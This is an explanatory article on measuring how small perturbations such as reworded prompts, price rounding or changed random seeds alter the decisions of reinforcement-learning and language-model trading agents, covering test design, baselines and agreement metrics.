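# Perturbation sensitivity and chaotic divergence in trading agents

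## What a trading agent does and where chance enters

A trading agent is a program that repeatedly reads market data and its own account and chooses trades without a person approving each one. Some trading agents are neural networks that learned to trade by trial and error on old prices. Others give a written description of the market to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and turn its reply into orders. A perturbation here is a small change that a tester makes on purpose, such as a rounding difference in a price, a reworded instruction or a different sequence of random numbers. An agent of either kind is sensitive to perturbation when a change that should not matter alters what it buys or sells.

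A trading agent's small error may grow because each trade changes the account, and the agent reads the account before it trades again. In much other software, a small error stays small.

### One decision cycle

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a live test of language-model traders, describes the agent's work as a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. An observation is everything the agent receives before a decision. In this test, it starts with current prices and the agent's holdings, and the agent adds whatever it looks up. The agent then chooses an action, which can be an order, a target position or doing nothing. The surrounding software sends any order to a market or a simulator. If a trade results, the agent's cash and holdings change, and the next observation includes the updated account.

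An order becomes a trade only when it is matched with a buyer or seller. *Can Large Language Models Trade* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) presents a simulated stock market and prints one agent's decision in full. The stock pays an expected dividend of $1.40 and the interest rate is 5%, so the agent values a share at 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. The price is $29, and the agent offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 or higher. The simulator checks that the agent owns the shares and places the offer in the order book. All, some or none of the shares may then sell, so the same order can leave the agent with different amounts of cash and stock.

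Agents run this loop at very different speeds. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on live markets, starts a new round of decisions every four hours. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents set part of their own timetable. The study ran 200 language-model agents, each with a paper account of $100,000, in which prices were live but trades were simulated. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Opus 5.5, started its morning cycle on 2 October 2026 at 13:24 UTC, six minutes before the US market opened. It posted a plan to invest its cash at 14:15 and scheduled a second cycle for that time, which carried out the plan. A third cycle checked the positions before the close. Plans and notes therefore pass from one cycle to the next along with the account, so an oddity in the morning's text can become a trade an hour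 later.

### Two kinds of agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, describe almost the simplest version. Their agent's inputs are its cash, its holdings, the closing prices of 20 large American stocks and a set of technical indicators, which summarise recent price movements. Its action is how many shares of each stock to buy or sell. Its reward is r = v′ − v, the account's value after the step minus its value before. They trained the agent on daily prices from 2000 to 2018, then ran a backtest, which is a test on past prices, over 2019 and 2020.

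Training produces a policy, a function that takes in a list of numbers and outputs a trade. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, feed their policy 13 numbers a day. Nine describe the market. The other four describe the account: the share in cash, the share in the risky fund, the profit so far, and the drawdown, which is the fall from the account's highest value. They argue that the policy needs the account numbers because the same price move has different consequences for an agent that is fully invested and for one that holds cash. After training ends, the policy no longer changes, and the program computes the reward only as a record.

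A language model can trade without any training of this sort, because a developer can give it written instructions. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), the software writes a short summary before every decision, listing the agent's cash, account value, current positions and the best available prices. The model replies with requests to look something up or place an order, or it makes no request. It keeps no memory from one step to the next. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), the agent also has a memory, so its action at time t is a = f(o, M), where o is the current observation and M is a store of earlier ones.

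Some trading agents combine a language model with a numerical policy. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) trained a numerical policy that reads 421 numbers a day for 30 stocks. Of those numbers, 120 are scores that a language model gave to news articles.

The perturbations a tester can use depend on the kind of agent. Rewording an instruction may well change a language model's behavior, but it cannot affect a numerical policy that reads no words. Changing the fourth decimal of a price alters the input to both, though the language model receives different text and the numerical policy receives a slightly different number.

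### Where chance enters

In reinforcement learning, much of the chance enters during training, before the agent trades. Training uses random numbers to set the network's starting values and to choose which actions it tries. A seed is the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws, so training on the same data with another seed yields another policy. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) reports results for different seeds with the same training set-up and test period, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common training method that limits how far each update can move the policy). The learner's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of volatility, was +1.33 with seed 42 and −3.06 with seed 0.

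Other agents vary far less. Duong and Huynh trained theirs with five seeds and found an average total return of 27.3% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Their returns probably vary little partly because a fixed rule supplies 60% of each position and the learned policy only 40%. Yerra and Allam used 21 seeds and found an average Sharpe ratio of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the problem of variation across seeds to 2018 experiments by Henderson and colleagues on simulated control tasks, where changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. Wang and Zhang concede that they do not report variation across runs, so a reader cannot tell how much of their best agent's 55.5% annual return was due to chance.

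A language model draws its random numbers later, while it writes. It gives every candidate for the next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of word i and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks. Suppose the model can pick only "buy" or "hold", with scores of 2.0 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1 it picks "buy" 62% of the time, at 0.6 about 70% and at 0.1 more than 99%. At 0 it always picks the most probable word, although rounding in the hardware can still change which word that is when two scores are nearly equal.

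In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 for 3,505 accounts that traded real money. They also gave several models each recorded situation three times at that temperature and removed the option of doing nothing. Every model they report changed its choice of asset or direction in at least a third of the cases.

Fixing the seed can make such draws repeatable, but not with every provider. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) could set seeds for the models they ran on their own machines. They note that OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic outputs" for a fixed seed, and Google's service did not allow reproduction by seed.

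One decision may also take many exchanges between the model and its tools, so an early difference can grow before the agent places an order. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) ran five models with ten seeds each on a general test of tool use. Scores hardly varied when the task took one exchange, but deviated by up to about 3% over several exchanges because an early difference altered the later calls. This deviation is modest, and the test did not involve trading.

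The remaining chance comes from outside the agent and affects both kinds of agent. Data may arrive slightly earlier or later. Providers also revise old prices, so a backtest repeated on freshly downloaded data may not load the same history (*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application*, 2026). Chance can also affect which orders trade first. Lopez-Lira's simulator shuffles the agents' submissions in each round, and the earlier of two orders at the same price trades first.

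It is less clear how much timing matters. Fayaz and colleagues started their agents each morning in an order that changed daily, so an agent's place in the queue determined whether it saw another agent's newest post before acting. Seeing the post made the agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase from it. There was no detectable effect on that morning's trades, though the data could not rule out an effect of up to about nine percentage points.

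Barton and colleagues found larger differences in money. They ran identical set-ups on schedules shifted by 15 minutes and reported three comparisons: a loss of $88 against a gain of $21, a gain of $17 against a loss of $38, and a gain of $9 against a loss of $75. Prices move in 15 minutes, and an agent that reads new prices has some reason to act differently, so these differences should not all be attributed to noise.

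### Frozen replay and closed-loop runs

A tester measuring how far an error spreads must choose whether to let it affect the agent's later decisions. In a closed-loop run, the agent's past trades and notes shape what it observes later. In a frozen replay, every decision starts from a recorded situation, so earlier differences do not carry forward.

Suppose an agent begins on Monday with $10,000, and the only stock it follows costs $100 a share. In run A it buys 50 shares. In run B one randomly drawn word comes out differently, and the agent buys nothing. Prices and instructions are the same in both runs. The agent doesn't trade on Tuesday in either run.

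| What the agent reads about its account | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, share price $104 | $5,000 cash, 50 shares, total $10,200 | $10,000 cash, no shares, total $10,000 |
| Wednesday, share price $98 | $5,000 cash, 50 shares, total $9,900, down 2.9% from its peak | $10,000 cash, no shares, total $10,000, no fall |

Now let the agent's instructions tell it to sell everything once the account has fallen 2% from its peak. On Wednesday it sells in run A, while in run B it has nothing to sell. The two runs disagree on two days out of three, although only Monday's decision was odd, and from Tuesday on every observation of the account is different. (Run B also happens to be $100 richer.)

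A frozen replay of run A would still show Monday's missed purchase. But on Tuesday the tester would present the account from run A, including the 50 shares that the agent did not buy this time, and on Wednesday the agent would sell them as before. The replay would therefore differ from run A on only one of the three days.

Both counts are correct. The replay measures how steady single decisions are, and the closed-loop run measures the effects of unsteady ones. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations from their live system. They say replay can show how an agent behaves in a frozen context, but they refuse to draw any conclusion about live profits from it. In a closed-loop run, earlier decisions affect later ones, so by Wednesday the tester can no longer tell whether a new disagreement comes from fresh randomness or from what happened on Monday.

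The prices in a backtest are fixed, but the account usually changes with the agent's trades. In *StockBench* (2025), the simulator locks in the agent's new portfolio and moves on to the next day, which makes the backtest a closed-loop run. The simulator itself can be free of randomness. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) built one this way in *AlphaForgeBench*, so that any difference between runs had to come from the language model.

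Paper trades do not move prices, so in the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues a slip could affect later accounts and notes but never the market. In the simulated market built by Saxena and colleagues, the models' outputs also affect the price. Six language models forecast the price of an asset, and the market sets the price by adding a dividend of 3 to the average forecast and dividing the sum by 1.05. If one model raises its forecast by 6, the price rises by about 0.95, and all six models read the new price in the next round. When Saxena and colleagues mixed different models in one market, runs with identical set-ups sometimes settled at the asset's fundamental value of 60 and sometimes produced repeated bubbles.

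### Telling information from noise

A trading agent should react to information and ignore noise, so a test of its sensitivity needs a way to tell the two apart. Steadiness alone does not make an agent good. An agent that buys an index fund on the first day and never trades again would act the same under any perturbation, but it would also ignore all news.

A large change in position after a small change in input is not necessarily a fault. In a rising market, Duong and Huynh's fixed rule aims to hold 100% of the account in the risky fund, but only 50% once an index of expected volatility reaches 0.8 standard deviations above its average over the past year. Since the rule supplies 60% of the position, a move in the index from 0.79 to 0.80 takes 30% of the account out of the fund, if the learned part doesn't change. The designers wanted the agent to cut risk under stress, and the threshold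 had to be set at some value, but a tester who changed the index by that 0.01 would call the agent fragile.

Researchers draw the line between tolerable and excessive sensitivity in five ways. Some use the word chaos only when the gap between two nearly identical runs grows exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Others hold that an agent has no strategy at all if it cannot repeat its actions under the same conditions. A third group accepts changed actions as long as the outcomes do not get worse. A fourth requires the same input to always produce the same action, whatever the effect on profit. A fifth judges an agent by the most harmful small change a tester can find, however well the agent copes with the average one.

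## How to build a perturbation test

Before they can argue about an agent's sensitivity, all five groups need to measure how much more its trades change under a small perturbation than when a tester reruns it unchanged. The repeat baseline is the disagreement between unchanged runs. The excess disagreement is the disagreement under the perturbation minus that baseline.

### One run of each proves nothing

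Comparing one run of the original agent with one run of the changed agent doesn't reliably show whether the change affected its trades, because the agent's decisions can vary even when nothing changes. Suppose a language-model agent, shown a particular market, buys 60% of the time and holds 40%. Two runs with the same prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. A tester who reworded the prompt for the second run would therefore blame the rewording about half the time, even if it had no effect. The tester could also easily miss a real effect. If the rewording raised the share of purchases from 60% to 90%, one run of each would still agree 58% of the time.

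Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that each output of a language model is a single draw from a distribution, so a tester has to compare distributions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on a benchmark of programming tasks, and a set-up's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, and standard deviations still exceeded 1.5 points.

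Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, ran a similar check on trading systems in which several language-model agents confer before a final decision. Their study concerns deliberate manipulation, but the repetition check is useful on its own. They reran each of 31 test cells three times at temperature 0, where a cell combined one system design with one test condition. All runs used the same 50 asset-days (ten dates for each of five assets). They chose the dates by a fixed rule based on the system's undisturbed behavior, so the rerun results could not influence the choice. A cell's score was the percentage of eligible asset-days on which the decision changed in a specified way.

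Scores from two repetitions differed by 4.2 percentage points on average, and 90% of pairs differed by at most 11 points. The standard deviation across repetitions was about 4.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.4 points for the difference between two single runs. A five-point gap between one clean run and one perturbed run would therefore be within the normal variation between repetitions.

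The check has limits, some of which Na and colleagues state. It covers one set of 50 asset-days, so it measures noise between repetitions but not variation between dates. Three repetitions are also too few to reliably estimate the noise in any single cell. Which days counted depended on the original undisturbed run, and none of the 31 cells repeats that run, so the figures leave out any noise in the clean decisions.

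### The order of work

The tester first holds constant everything that could change by accident: the code, the model version, the market data, the prompt and the starting account, including any notes the agent keeps. The tester also needs records, because live systems change constantly. Barton and colleagues match each past decision to the prompt template and settings in force at that moment. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes a testbed that logs observations, decisions, orders, completed trades, the account and the memory, so that another researcher can replay a run. Some of Xue's results come from stored model replies, which makes them reproducible. But a tester measuring a repeat baseline must turn this storage off, because a program that returns the same saved reply twice will show perfect agreement however erratic the model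 is.

The next step is to repeat the unchanged run. A numerical policy that always takes its highest-scoring action should behave identically each time, and a few repeats can confirm this. A language model needs many more. If an agent takes some odd action in 5% of runs, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), which asked a company's document-search assistant 739 questions ten times each, acknowledges that ten runs limit precision for rare events.

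*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends using a power analysis to calculate how many runs a tester needs to detect an effect of a given size. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, detecting a rise in purchases from 60% to 70% in one recorded situation takes about 350 clean runs and 350 perturbed runs. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% takes about 30 of each.

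The repeats should also cover many days, because results from 350 runs of a single day may not apply to other days. Trades on the same day share the same market, and Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their error margins about 2.5 times too narrow, so they now treat the day as the unit.

The same group learned to run a "null arm", a comparison between identical set-ups. Prompt templates that matched byte for byte produced a spread of about $3,500 in results, so the group treats any smaller difference as noise.

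Then the tester changes one thing in the agent's input and nothing else. If the agent sees a price one cent higher, the simulator should still fill its orders at the original price. Otherwise profits would change even if the agent made the same decision.

The tester runs equal numbers of perturbed and unchanged repeats, alternating between them where possible. If a provider updates its model during the test, the update then affects both arms about equally.

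For the comparison, Rauba and colleagues take k outputs from each arm. They compute how similar the clean outputs are to one another and how similar they are to the perturbed outputs, then measure the distance between those two sets of similarities. To find out whether chance could produce such a distance, they pool all 2k outputs, shuffle the labels "clean" and "perturbed" B times and recompute the distance each time. If c of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, then

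p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

The shuffling needs no new model calls, which are usually the main cost. Rauba and colleagues compare the meaning of texts, but for a trading agent the similarity can simply be 1 if two actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

With actions this simple, the tester can also shuffle the labels and compare the share of purchases directly. Suppose the agent buys in six of ten clean runs and nine of ten perturbed runs. About 30% of all possible shuffles give a gap at least that wide, so ten runs per arm are too few to distinguish even this large a difference from chance. A high p-value wouldn't show that the perturbation had no effect, since a small sample can miss a real one. A tester who tries 20 harmless perturbations at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, so it helps to list the perturbations beforehand and correct for the number tested.

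### Choosing a change that should not matter

A perturbation test is a form of metamorphic testing, which is used when nobody knows the correct output for a given input. The tester instead checks a relation between the outputs for two related inputs. Nobody knows tomorrow's best trade, but a tester can often say that two observations should lead to the same trade. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gathered 191 such relations from research on language processing, the simplest being that paraphrasing the input should leave the output unchanged. The difficulty is justifying, for each kind of change, why the output should stay the same, and the justification usually depends on the size of the change.

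A change to a reported price should stay within the spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller asks. If buyers offer $99.98 and sellers ask $100.02, reported prices of $100.00 and $100.01 describe the same market, because the agent would pay $100.02 in either case. A change smaller than one tick, the smallest step by which an exchange lets a price move, is safer still because no order can use it. The change must also be small relative to the price moves on which the agent trades. One cent is 0.01% of a $100 share, which is trivial for an agent that follows daily returns but half the signal for one that reacts to moves of 0.02%. After changing a price, the tester should recompute the indicators and account value that depend on it, or the agent will receive contradictory data.

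For comparison, Xue added noise of 5, 10 and 20% to prices and volumes to test whether warning signs of losses still appear in corrupted data. Even 5% noise is about $5 on a $100 share, or 500 one-cent ticks, and a sensible trader might well respond to a change that large.

**Indicators.** Rounding an indicator is harmless if it changes the value no more than the uncertainty in the prices already does. The tester can find that limit by moving the underlying prices one tick and measuring how far the recomputed indicator shifts. For instance, if no closing price moves by more than one tick, a 20-day average of those prices cannot either. Rounding can still push an indicator across a threshold in the agent's instructions. If the instructions call for a sale at 70, rounding 69.96 to 70.0 can trigger one. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models amplify small movements even without such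 a threshold, because they must turn continuous indicators into a choice between buying, holding and selling.

**Layout and order.** A tester can write a price as "$1,000" or "1000 USD", or turn a table into a list. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tests document-handling systems on the principle that changing the format should not change the substance of the output. Reordering headlines is also harmless if the agent sees the same headlines, with the same times attached, and hasn't been told that the first is the most important. The tester must check that the software doesn't cut the list short, because shuffling a list before a cut changes what the agent can see. Barton and colleagues' live agents saw only the top three assets in each ranking. Among the biggest gainers, they chose assets just inside the cut 1.75 times as often as those just outside it.

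A paraphrase has to keep every number, limit and priority, as well as the force of each instruction. "Sell everything once the account has fallen 2% from its peak" can become "When the account stands 2% below its high, close all positions", but not "consider reducing exposure after a 2% fall", which gives the agent a choice it did not have. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the agent's trades should approve the wording. The tester needs several paraphrases, because a single one is weak evidence about the effect of rewording in general.

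**Decision time.** Shifting an agent's start time is a small perturbation if no new data arrive in between. An agent that reads yesterday's closing prices sees the same data at 10:00 and 10:05, apart from the time itself. If the shift crosses a price update, a news release or the market's opening, the agent has new information. The 15-minute shifts in Barton and colleagues' live comparisons gave the agents new information in this way.

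A change of random seed can't be made small or large, because seed 43 is no closer to seed 42 than seed 7,000 is. Changing the decision seed also requires a different baseline from the other perturbations. If the unchanged repeats already use fresh seeds, the excess disagreement will be zero by construction. To isolate the seed's effect, the tester holds it fixed in the baseline and varies it in the perturbed arm.

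Changing the training seed requires retraining the agent, so it tests the training method rather than the particular policy that someone plans to use. Duong and Huynh retrained all their reinforcement-learning methods on the same five seeds. Their own method had the highest average return, while a rival had the better average Sharpe ratio and smaller drawdowns. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* used three seeds for the strongest rival, the PPO learner whose results varied so widely, and reported an average Sharpe ratio of −0.755. It used only one seed for its own full system, which performed best, so a lucky seed may have inflated that result. Even five seeds may be too few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of learning programs on Atari games, in which comparing five-run averages produced false positives more than half the time.

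A false news story does not belong on this list, even if it differs from the true one by a single word. Changing "beat" to "missed" in a headline about a company's earnings reverses the news, and an agent that cannot detect the falsehood has good reason to sell. The size of a perturbation should be measured by how much it changes what a reasonable trader would conclude, not by the number of characters altered. False stories test whether an agent checks its sources, which is worth testing but is different from sensitivity to small changes. The same applies to *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which interferes with whole components such as an agent's record of its holdings.

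### Using the same random draws in both arms

Much of the noise in these comparisons comes from using different random draws in each arm. A tester who controls the draws can use the same ones in both arms, a technique called common random numbers. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) cites Glasserman and Yao's 1992 work on simulation for the idea.

Suppose the agent buys with probability 0.60 under the original prompt and 0.62 under the reworded one. For each decision, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the agent buys if u is below its probability. If both prompts use the same u, the decisions differ only when u falls between 0.60 and 0.62, which happens 2% of the time. If each prompt gets a separate draw, the decisions differ 47.6% of the time, and nearly all of that difference is noise.

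Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the general relation. If R and R′ are the scores in the two arms, then

Var(R − R′, separate draws) = Var(R − R′, shared draws) + 2 Cov(R, R′)

where the covariance is the one under shared draws. Sharing therefore helps whenever the same luck tends to push both arms the same way. Scoring a purchase as 1 and a hold as 0, the variance in the example falls from 0.476 to 0.020, so the tester needs about 24 times fewer runs. Real savings are smaller. Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same questions and needed up to 75% fewer samples. An agent's reply runs to many words, and once one word differs between the arms, later draws apply to different sentences.

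The unchanged repeats must also share random draws, or the baseline will contain noise that the perturbed comparison lacks. On the tester's own machine, these repeats should match almost exactly. The tester then repeats the whole comparison over many seeds, since an effect may appear under some draws and not others. *Cord* (2026) notes that the model has no random draws to share at temperature 0. A simulated market has its own random draws, which should be the same in the perturbed and unchanged runs.

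All this requires control of the sampler, which a company that sells access to a closed model may not give. OpenAI offers a seed setting that makes replies only mostly repeatable. It also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the company alters its servers' configuration, so a tester can at least discard pairs with different codes. Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that allowing longer replies generally makes this worse. That makes it harder to test agents that write out their reasoning before each trade. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, has a similar best-effort seed. These assurances are about repeating identical requests, so they don't cover a perturbed prompt.

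Some interfaces give the tester less control over randomness. A user reports in *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the company's newer interface does not accept a seed. According to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting and two related controls. Without these controls, a tester has to use separate draws and pay for more runs.

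### Replaying decisions and running the whole loop

A frozen replay and a closed-loop run need different preparation. For the replay, the tester saves the full observation at every step of a reference run, including the agent's notes, and gives each observation to the agent many times with and without the perturbation. This shows in which situations the agent's decisions vary, and the tester can examine the steps behind a decision to find the cause. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* traced each divergence between unperturbed runs to the stage where it first arose. For a trading agent, the tester can do the equivalent by logging every lookup and intermediate text and finding the first one that differs.

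In the closed-loop run, both arms start from the same account. A single early perturbation shows how far the effects of one disturbance spread. If the tester perturbs every step, they can't separate the growth of earlier disturbances from the accumulation of new ones.

An agent can look steady in replay and still drift. If a perturbation changes only 1% of its decisions, the chance of at least one change over 200 independent decisions is 87%, and the account may differ from then on. Whether the difference grows or fades depends on the agent's rules and on the market. Only the closed-loop run shows which happens, but it can't isolate the decisions responsible. A replay built from a clean run contains only the accounts that run reached, so it's worth saving some situations from the perturbed runs and replaying those as well.

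### Changes that should matter

An agent that ignores its input would pass every test described so far. The tester therefore also needs positive controls, which are changes that a sound agent must react to. The best controls have a correct answer that follows from the agent's own instructions. If the instructions say to sell everything after a 2% fall, the tester can show the agent an account that has fallen 5%. Other controls come from metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* lists relations in which swapping two names should reverse the answer. A headline about one company buying another would suit this kind of test, because the buyer and the target usually call for different trades.

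Five published trading agents did badly on the perturbation test in *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the test covered 30 moments for each of ten large American stocks between January 2022 and June 2023. Li and colleagues removed or altered important events, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and changed the technical and company indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were reciting remembered market history. This was possible because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after the test period ended.

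That explanation is plausible, but the figure is not strictly a failure rate, because some altered inputs may have left the original prediction reasonable and the measure has no predetermined right answer to check against. A tester can reduce both problems by using instructions with definite consequences and dates after the model's training ended, as Na and colleagues did with prices from the first quarter of 2026.

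An agent that trades differently after receiving a warning may be responding to the warning's content or merely to an extra paragraph. Xue separated these two causes by giving agents a true risk report, a placebo report or no report. In some cases agents had higher short-term returns with the placebo or no report than with the true one, so a tester should judge a positive control by whether the agent made the required change, not by its profit.

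## How to measure divergence in actions and outcomes

A tester comparing clean and perturbed runs usually needs more than one measure of how far apart they are. Two runs can choose the same action on most days and still end with very different amounts of money, or they can trade differently for weeks and end with the same amount.

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent follows one stock for 20 trading days and chooses each day to buy, hold or sell. Buying puts the whole account into the stock at that day's closing price, and selling turns it all back into cash. Run A is clean and run B is perturbed.

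| | Buys on days | Sells on days | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3, 10, 16 | 8, 13, 19 | 14 days |
| Run B | 6, 10, 16 | 8, 14, 19 | 14 days |

The runs choose different actions on days 3, 6, 13 and 14.

### Counting matching actions

The agreement rate is the share of steps at which two runs choose the same action:

agreement = (1/T) Σ_t 1[a_t = b_t]

Here T is the number of steps, a_t and b_t are the two runs' actions at step t, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Runs A and B agree on 16 of 20 days, so their agreement rate is 0.80 and their disagreement rate is 0.20.

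With more than two runs, a tester can average over all pairs of runs, as Zhang and colleagues did with five runs per setting. Counting the steps at which every run agrees gives a lower agreement figure. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had language-model agents judge whether artificial return series were predictable. Each agent judged 40 series three times. With the model Opus, all three verdicts matched for 82.5% of the series, and pairs of verdicts disagreed 12% of the time. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so the pairwise disagreement is two thirds of the remaining 17.5%, or about 12%. Pairwise disagreement was 15% for the model Sol and 20% for Terra. With Qwen3-32B, all three verdicts matched for only 30% of the series, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses.

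The agreement rate is based on action labels, which may not reflect what the actions do. In Zhang and colleagues' trading task, a purchase used all available cash, so "buy" had the same effect as "hold" when an agent was already fully invested. A tester comparing labels would count these as a disagreement even though neither run traded. The agreement rate also gives a switch from buying to selling the same weight as a switch from buying to holding.

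Some flips happen because two actions are nearly tied. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studied how often the preferred actions of game-playing agents change during training. Few of the changes were between actions with identical effects. But changes were less frequent under a training method that widened the gap in estimated value between the best and second-best actions, so near-ties probably explain some of them. A tester who can see a numerical policy's scores should record them with the action, because a flip between scores of 0.501 and 0.499 is less surprising than one between 0.9 and 0.1.

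### Correcting for chance agreement

Two runs that mostly hold will agree on most days even if they buy and sell at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = Σ_k p_A(k) p_B(k)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_A(k) and p_B(k) are the shares of days on which each run chose action k. The chance agreement, p_e, is what the tester would expect if each run kept its mix of actions but spread them over the days at random. Both invented runs hold on 70% of days, buy on 15% and sell on 15%, so

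p_e = 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

κ = (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The raw agreement rate of 0.80 looks high mainly because the agent usually holds.

Kappa can understate how similar two runs are when the agent seldom trades. Suppose two runs each buy once in 20 days, one day apart, and otherwise hold. They agree on 18 days, a rate of 0.90, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05 even though the accounts may hardly differ. If both runs hold every day, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). Some textbooks label ranges of kappa as "fair" or "substantial", but these labels are of little use here because the same kappa can mean different things for agents that trade often and agents that trade rarely.

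### How often a random policy disagrees with itself

Imagine a policy that pays no attention to the market and each day holds with probability 0.70, buys with probability 0.15 and sells with probability 0.15. In two separate runs, the chance that both choose action a is p_a × p_a. Adding up these chances gives the agreement rate, so

self-disagreement = 1 − Σ_a p_a²

The result for this policy is 1 − 0.535 = 0.465, so two unperturbed runs would differ on nearly half of all days. The rate would be two thirds for a policy that chose evenly among three actions and zero for one that always chose the same action. A real agent's probabilities change with the situation, so the tester has to calculate this rate for each recorded situation and then average the results.

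Suppose the tester reruns the invented agent many times and finds that unchanged runs disagree with one another on 12% of days, while clean and perturbed runs disagree on 20%. Then

excess disagreement = 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08

or 8 percentage points, which is 1.6 days in 20. Runs A and B differed on four days, but two unchanged runs would differ on 2.4 days on average. If the days were independent, an unchanged pair would differ on four or more days about 21% of the time. Looking at A and B alone, nobody could say which flips the perturbation caused.

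The baseline can be much lower than 12%. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) ran its trading agents at temperature 0 on local machines, set up so that a reply did not depend on which other requests the machine was processing. Identical prompts got identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. When an agent is this consistent, the tester can attribute most flips to the perturbation.

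Excess disagreement can also be zero or negative when a perturbation has a real effect. The agent in the earlier example buys in 60% of clean runs and in 90% of runs after a tester rewords its prompt. Two clean runs disagree 48% of the time, but a clean and a perturbed run disagree only 42% of the time, because the perturbed agent is more consistent. The excess is therefore −6 points. If the rewording instead raised purchases from 50% to 100% of runs, the excess would be zero.

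The similarity test from Rauba and colleagues has the same gap if the tester scores a pair of actions as simply the same or different. They warn that their test detects only changes that appear in the similarity scores. One remedy is to measure self-disagreement in both arms and subtract the average of the two. If p_a and q_a are the clean and perturbed probabilities of action a, this gives

(1 − Σ_a p_a q_a) − ½[(1 − Σ_a p_a²) + (1 − Σ_a q_a²)] = ½ Σ_a (p_a − q_a)²

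The result is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the 60% and 90% case it is 0.42 − ½(0.48 + 0.18) = 0.09. This requires a second set of comparisons, among the perturbed runs.

### Comparing action distributions

The tester can also compare the probabilities directly, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ_a |p_a − q_a|

The total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. For the agent whose purchase rate goes from 60% to 90%, it is 0.30. The distance is also the lowest disagreement rate that any way of sharing random draws could produce. The agent that bought with probability 0.60 under one prompt and 0.62 under another reached this minimum when both prompts used the same draws, so its action changed only 2% of the time.

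The total variation distance does not depend on when each action happened. Runs A and B both have 14 holds, three buys and three sells, so the distance between their overall mixes is zero even though their actions differ on four days. To avoid this, the tester should compute the distance separately for each recorded situation in a frozen replay, using many repeats, and then average the results.

Small samples inflate the distance. If an agent buys 60% of the time in both arms and the tester runs each arm ten times, the measured distance will average about 0.17 even though the true distance is zero. The tester needs to compare the result with the distance between two batches of unchanged runs, or shuffle the labels as before. The measure also works only when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Orders for 100 and 101 shares count as entirely different, so if the agent chooses amounts,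 the tester needs a measure based on its holdings.

### When runs separate and how far

The time to the first differing action is

τ = min{t : a_t ≠ b_t}

Runs A and B first take different actions on day 3. The day of the first flip is especially useful in a closed-loop run. If order sizes and prices also match, both runs have made the same trades and have the same account until that day, so an earlier difference in trades can't have caused the flip. The agent's private notes may already have diverged, however.

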